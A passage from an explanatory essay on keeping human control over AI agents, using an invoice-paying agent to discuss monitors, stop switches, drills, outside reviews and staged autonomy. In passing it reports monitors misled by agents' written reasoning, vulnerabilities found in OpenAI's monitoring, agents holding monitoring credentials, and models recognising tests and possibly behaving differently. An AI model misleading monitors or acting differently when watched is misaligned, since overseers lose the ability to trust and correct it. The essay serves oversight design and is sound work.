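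The rule depends on the monitors, which are imperfect and, by OpenAI's estimate, add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models they watch. They examine agents' actions as well as their written reasoning. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, monitors that read only the reasoning were misled by it. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that an agent is behaving well.

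The invoice-paying company can be stricter, since its clerk should already stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

### How the requirements depend on one another

Each of the six requirements can be in place and still achieve little because another is missing.

| In place | Missing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop switch | Alert | Nobody knows when to press it |
| Alert | Authority to stop | Staff investigate while the system keeps running |
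| Action log | Someone responsible for reading it | The evidence comes to light after the harm |
| Named owner | Action log | The owner cannot establish what went wrong or who should pay |
| Operating scope | Check at the boundary | The system leaves its scope unnoticed |
| Skilled overseer | Signal showing who is in control | Two people each assume that the other is watching |

A simple calculation shows how much one weak link matters. For a person to prevent harm, four things have to happen in sequence:

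chance of a successful stop = chance of an alert × chance that someone reads it × chance that they decide to stop × chance that the stop works

Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the figures for the invoice agent are 90%, 90%, 50% and 95%. The clerk then stops only 38% of faults in time. Better monitoring software that raises the first figure to 99% would increase that share to 42%. Telling the clerk plainly that they may stop the agent on suspicion, and will not be blamed for it, might raise the third figure to 90% and the share stopped in time to 69%, at almost no cost.

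A safeguard that works independently is more valuable than another one that depends on earlier steps, because a payment cap still holds if the clerk misses the alert. OpenAI recommends overlapping controls that do not depend on one another, and its own agents' access to the monitoring tool's credentials shows why. If the company runs the gateway, the alerts and the stop button on one server, one crash disables all three, but the bank's limits and emergency phone line would still work.

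### A drill for the invoice agent

The company can estimate these figures only by testing the whole arrangement. The clerk's tests, described earlier, show whether one person has kept their skills. A drill should also involve the software, the managers, the bank and the agent's supplier.

The planted fault should be slow enough to stay below the caps, since a fast one would test little besides the caps. The company creates a test supplier whose bank account it owns, so no money leaves its control. Somebody outside the accounts department then duplicates that supplier's old purchase orders. From 12:30 on the last Friday of the month, while the usual clerk is on holiday and half the department is at lunch, the agent pays the test supplier €80 every ten minutes for invoices it has already settled.

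Only the drill leader, one contact at the bank and one at the software firm know about the drill. The leader can end it at any moment by a separate route. They also watch for unrelated faults, because a real emergency could begin during the drill.

The table gives targets and the results of an invented first attempt.

| Measure | How to measure it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to alert | From the first wrong payment until a person opens the alert | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
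| Time to stop | From then until the bank refuses the agent's next payment | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Reconstruction | An outside accountant, given only the log, lists every wrong payment and finds the change that caused them | 2 hours, no errors | 3 hours, one payment missing |
| Reaching the owner | From the stop until the person named in the liability map answers and makes a decision | 30 minutes | Software firm: 20 minutes; company: nobody, because the named manager had left |

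The first two targets add up to 25 minutes because the bank holds each payment for 30 minutes before sending it. A company that meets them loses nothing. In this drill the stop took 85 minutes, and the bank had sent six payments by then. They totalled €480, but at the €5,000 limit they would have totalled €30,000.

The measurement of the stop ends when the bank refuses a payment, because a click on the button does not show that payments have stopped. The drill leader judges the reconstruction by comparing the accountant's list with a list of the planted payments. Staff should not help the accountant, because they would fill the gaps in the log from memory.

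If the stand-in clerk spent 40 of the 60 minutes trying to reach a manager for permission, the company should write into the duty rota that whoever is covering may stop the agent. It also has to replace the departed manager's name in the liability map and find out why the log omitted a payment. It should then repeat the drill within a few weeks, at a different awkward time.

### How much a successful drill proves

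Drills are good at revealing faults and poor at proving that none remain. If every drill so far has succeeded, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of drills. After four successful drills in a year, this is 53%. A company would need 59 in a row to bring it below 5%, which is impractical for an exercise that occupies several people for an afternoon.

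An organization can test individual parts much more often than it can run a full drill. If software checks every morning that the stop button suspends the agent's login, 250 checks in a year without a failure put the highest plausible failure rate for that part at 1.2%. OpenAI similarly plans to use automated probes to test regularly whether its controls work. The organization can then use full drills to test what software cannot, such as whether a tired employee dares to press the button.

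An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. This matters a great deal if the company wants to know whether the agent itself would try to get around a refused payment, but less for the invoice drill, which mainly tests the people and software around the agent.

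Staff can recognise a drill too, and someone who has been through several may dismiss a real alert as another drill. The company should tell staff to treat every alert as real until the drill leader says otherwise.

### Drills in other industries

Older industries have already worked out many of the practical details.

| Setting | Exercise | Feature worth copying |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Emergency exercise every two years | Operators must be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first clear indications |
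| Merchant ships | Each crew member takes part in a fire drill and an abandon-ship drill every month | If more than a quarter of the crew missed the previous month's drills on that ship, the crew must hold them within 24 hours of leaving port |
| Certification of new airliners | Everyone must get out within 90 seconds in the dark | At most half the exits are usable, and the participants do not know which |
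| Online services | Netflix's program Chaos Monkey switches off live servers at random | The test uses the real system, at times when engineers are available to repair it |

The nuclear deadline resembles OpenAI's 30-minute rule, with the advantage that a regulator checks whether plants meet it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks how often plant staff classify emergencies and notify the authorities accurately and on time, in both drills and real events. It increases its scrutiny when the rate falls below 90%.

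The shipping rule accounts for changes in the crew. The invoice company could likewise hold an extra drill whenever it has a new clerk, a new model version or wider permissions. It could also adapt the blocked exits from the airliner test by disabling the stop button in one drill, so that the clerk has to find the bank's emergency number.

A real evacuation can also take much longer than the 90-second test allows. In January 2024, a Japan Airlines jet caught fire after a collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport. All 379 people on board survived, but the evacuation took more than ten minutes. The certification test is useful for comparing aircraft under fixed conditions, but its result doesn't predict how long a real evacuation will take. The same applies to the clerk's time on a Friday afternoon.

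### Outside checks

A company that designs and grades its own drills has an incentive to make them easy. AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims, and METR's work on Anthropic is a prominent example. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

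METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the review questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

An outsider can thus agree with a conclusion and still question the method behind it. This matters because a company that is right for the wrong reason may not notice when the real reason disappears. Suppose the invoice company took a year without a large loss as proof of good oversight, when the low payment cap had actually prevented large losses. It would then be wrong to raise the cap because of that record.

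Such reviews can also lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section of an earlier Anthropic report, and expected the public version of that report to change accordingly. But METR depends on the developer for access and cannot order it to stop anything, unlike a nuclear regulator, which can shut down a plant. A document review is also less demanding than a live test like the three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring.

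### Does oversight give cover to systems that nobody can oversee?

Ben Green makes the most serious criticism of the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government decisions, and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms by making them appear supervised, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the human overseer.

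Much of the evidence supports Green. People miss planted errors and approve dangerous commands, and more training or better displays have helped only modestly. Gaube and colleagues favour human oversight, but accept that bad design can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The problem is probably greater with agents than with the systems Green studied. METR's president, Chris Painter, told US senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

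Several of the safeguards do not depend on anybody noticing an error. A bank rejects a payment above the limit even if the clerk is not paying attention, and the 30-minute rule leads to a pause even if nobody understands what the agents are doing. Such safeguards work well for payments, but much less well for decisions such as refusing someone a welfare benefit, where the harm lies in the judgement itself and no numerical limit can separate fair decisions from unfair ones.

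Green's own remedy suggests another reply: agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Drills and planted errors can provide some of that evidence, but a company that runs them and ignores bad results does what Green describes. It has to be willing to withdraw a permission, or the whole system, when people repeatedly fail to control the system.

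### Widening an agent's autonomy in stages

Companies can avoid some of this problem by giving an agent little freedom at first and extending it only as evidence accumulates. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this "justified delegation". They would widen what an agent may do only where there is evidence of clear limits on its authority, reliable detection of failures, safe recovery and appropriate human control. They present the idea as a rule of thumb rather than a certifiable score, and warn that having a takeover button does not prove control.

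For the invoice agent, the stages could look like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Prepare payments for a clerk to check and send | 300 checked payments without an error, and one successful drill |
| Limited | Pay up to €500 at a time and €4,000 a day | 3,000 checked payments without an error, and two successful drills |
| Full | Pay up to €5,000 at a time and €40,000 a day | Continued success in quarterly drills |

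If *n* checked payments contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. With no errors, the trial stage therefore puts the rate below about 1%, and the limited stage puts it below about 0.1%. Even a 0.1% rate could mean one wrong payment a day at full volume, so the caps are still necessary.

Collecting this evidence is expensive. If the average payment is €40, the limited stage allows about 100 payments a day, so reaching 3,000 takes 30 working days. Checking each payment for ten minutes takes 500 hours in total, or €20,000 at €40 an hour. A small company may reasonably decide to stay at the limited stage and pay the remaining invoices by hand.

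A clean record is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform in unusual conditions, so each promotion requires drills as well as correct payments. The figures apply only to the version that the company tested, so the agent should go back at least one stage after a major model update. It should also go back after a failed drill, even if the company was at fault, for example because nobody could reach a manager. Demotion is the hardest part to enforce, because by then the department relies on the agent and may have reassigned the staff who used to do the work. The company should therefore write the conditions for demotion into the scope statement before the trial begins, and give the decision to somebody outside the accounts department.
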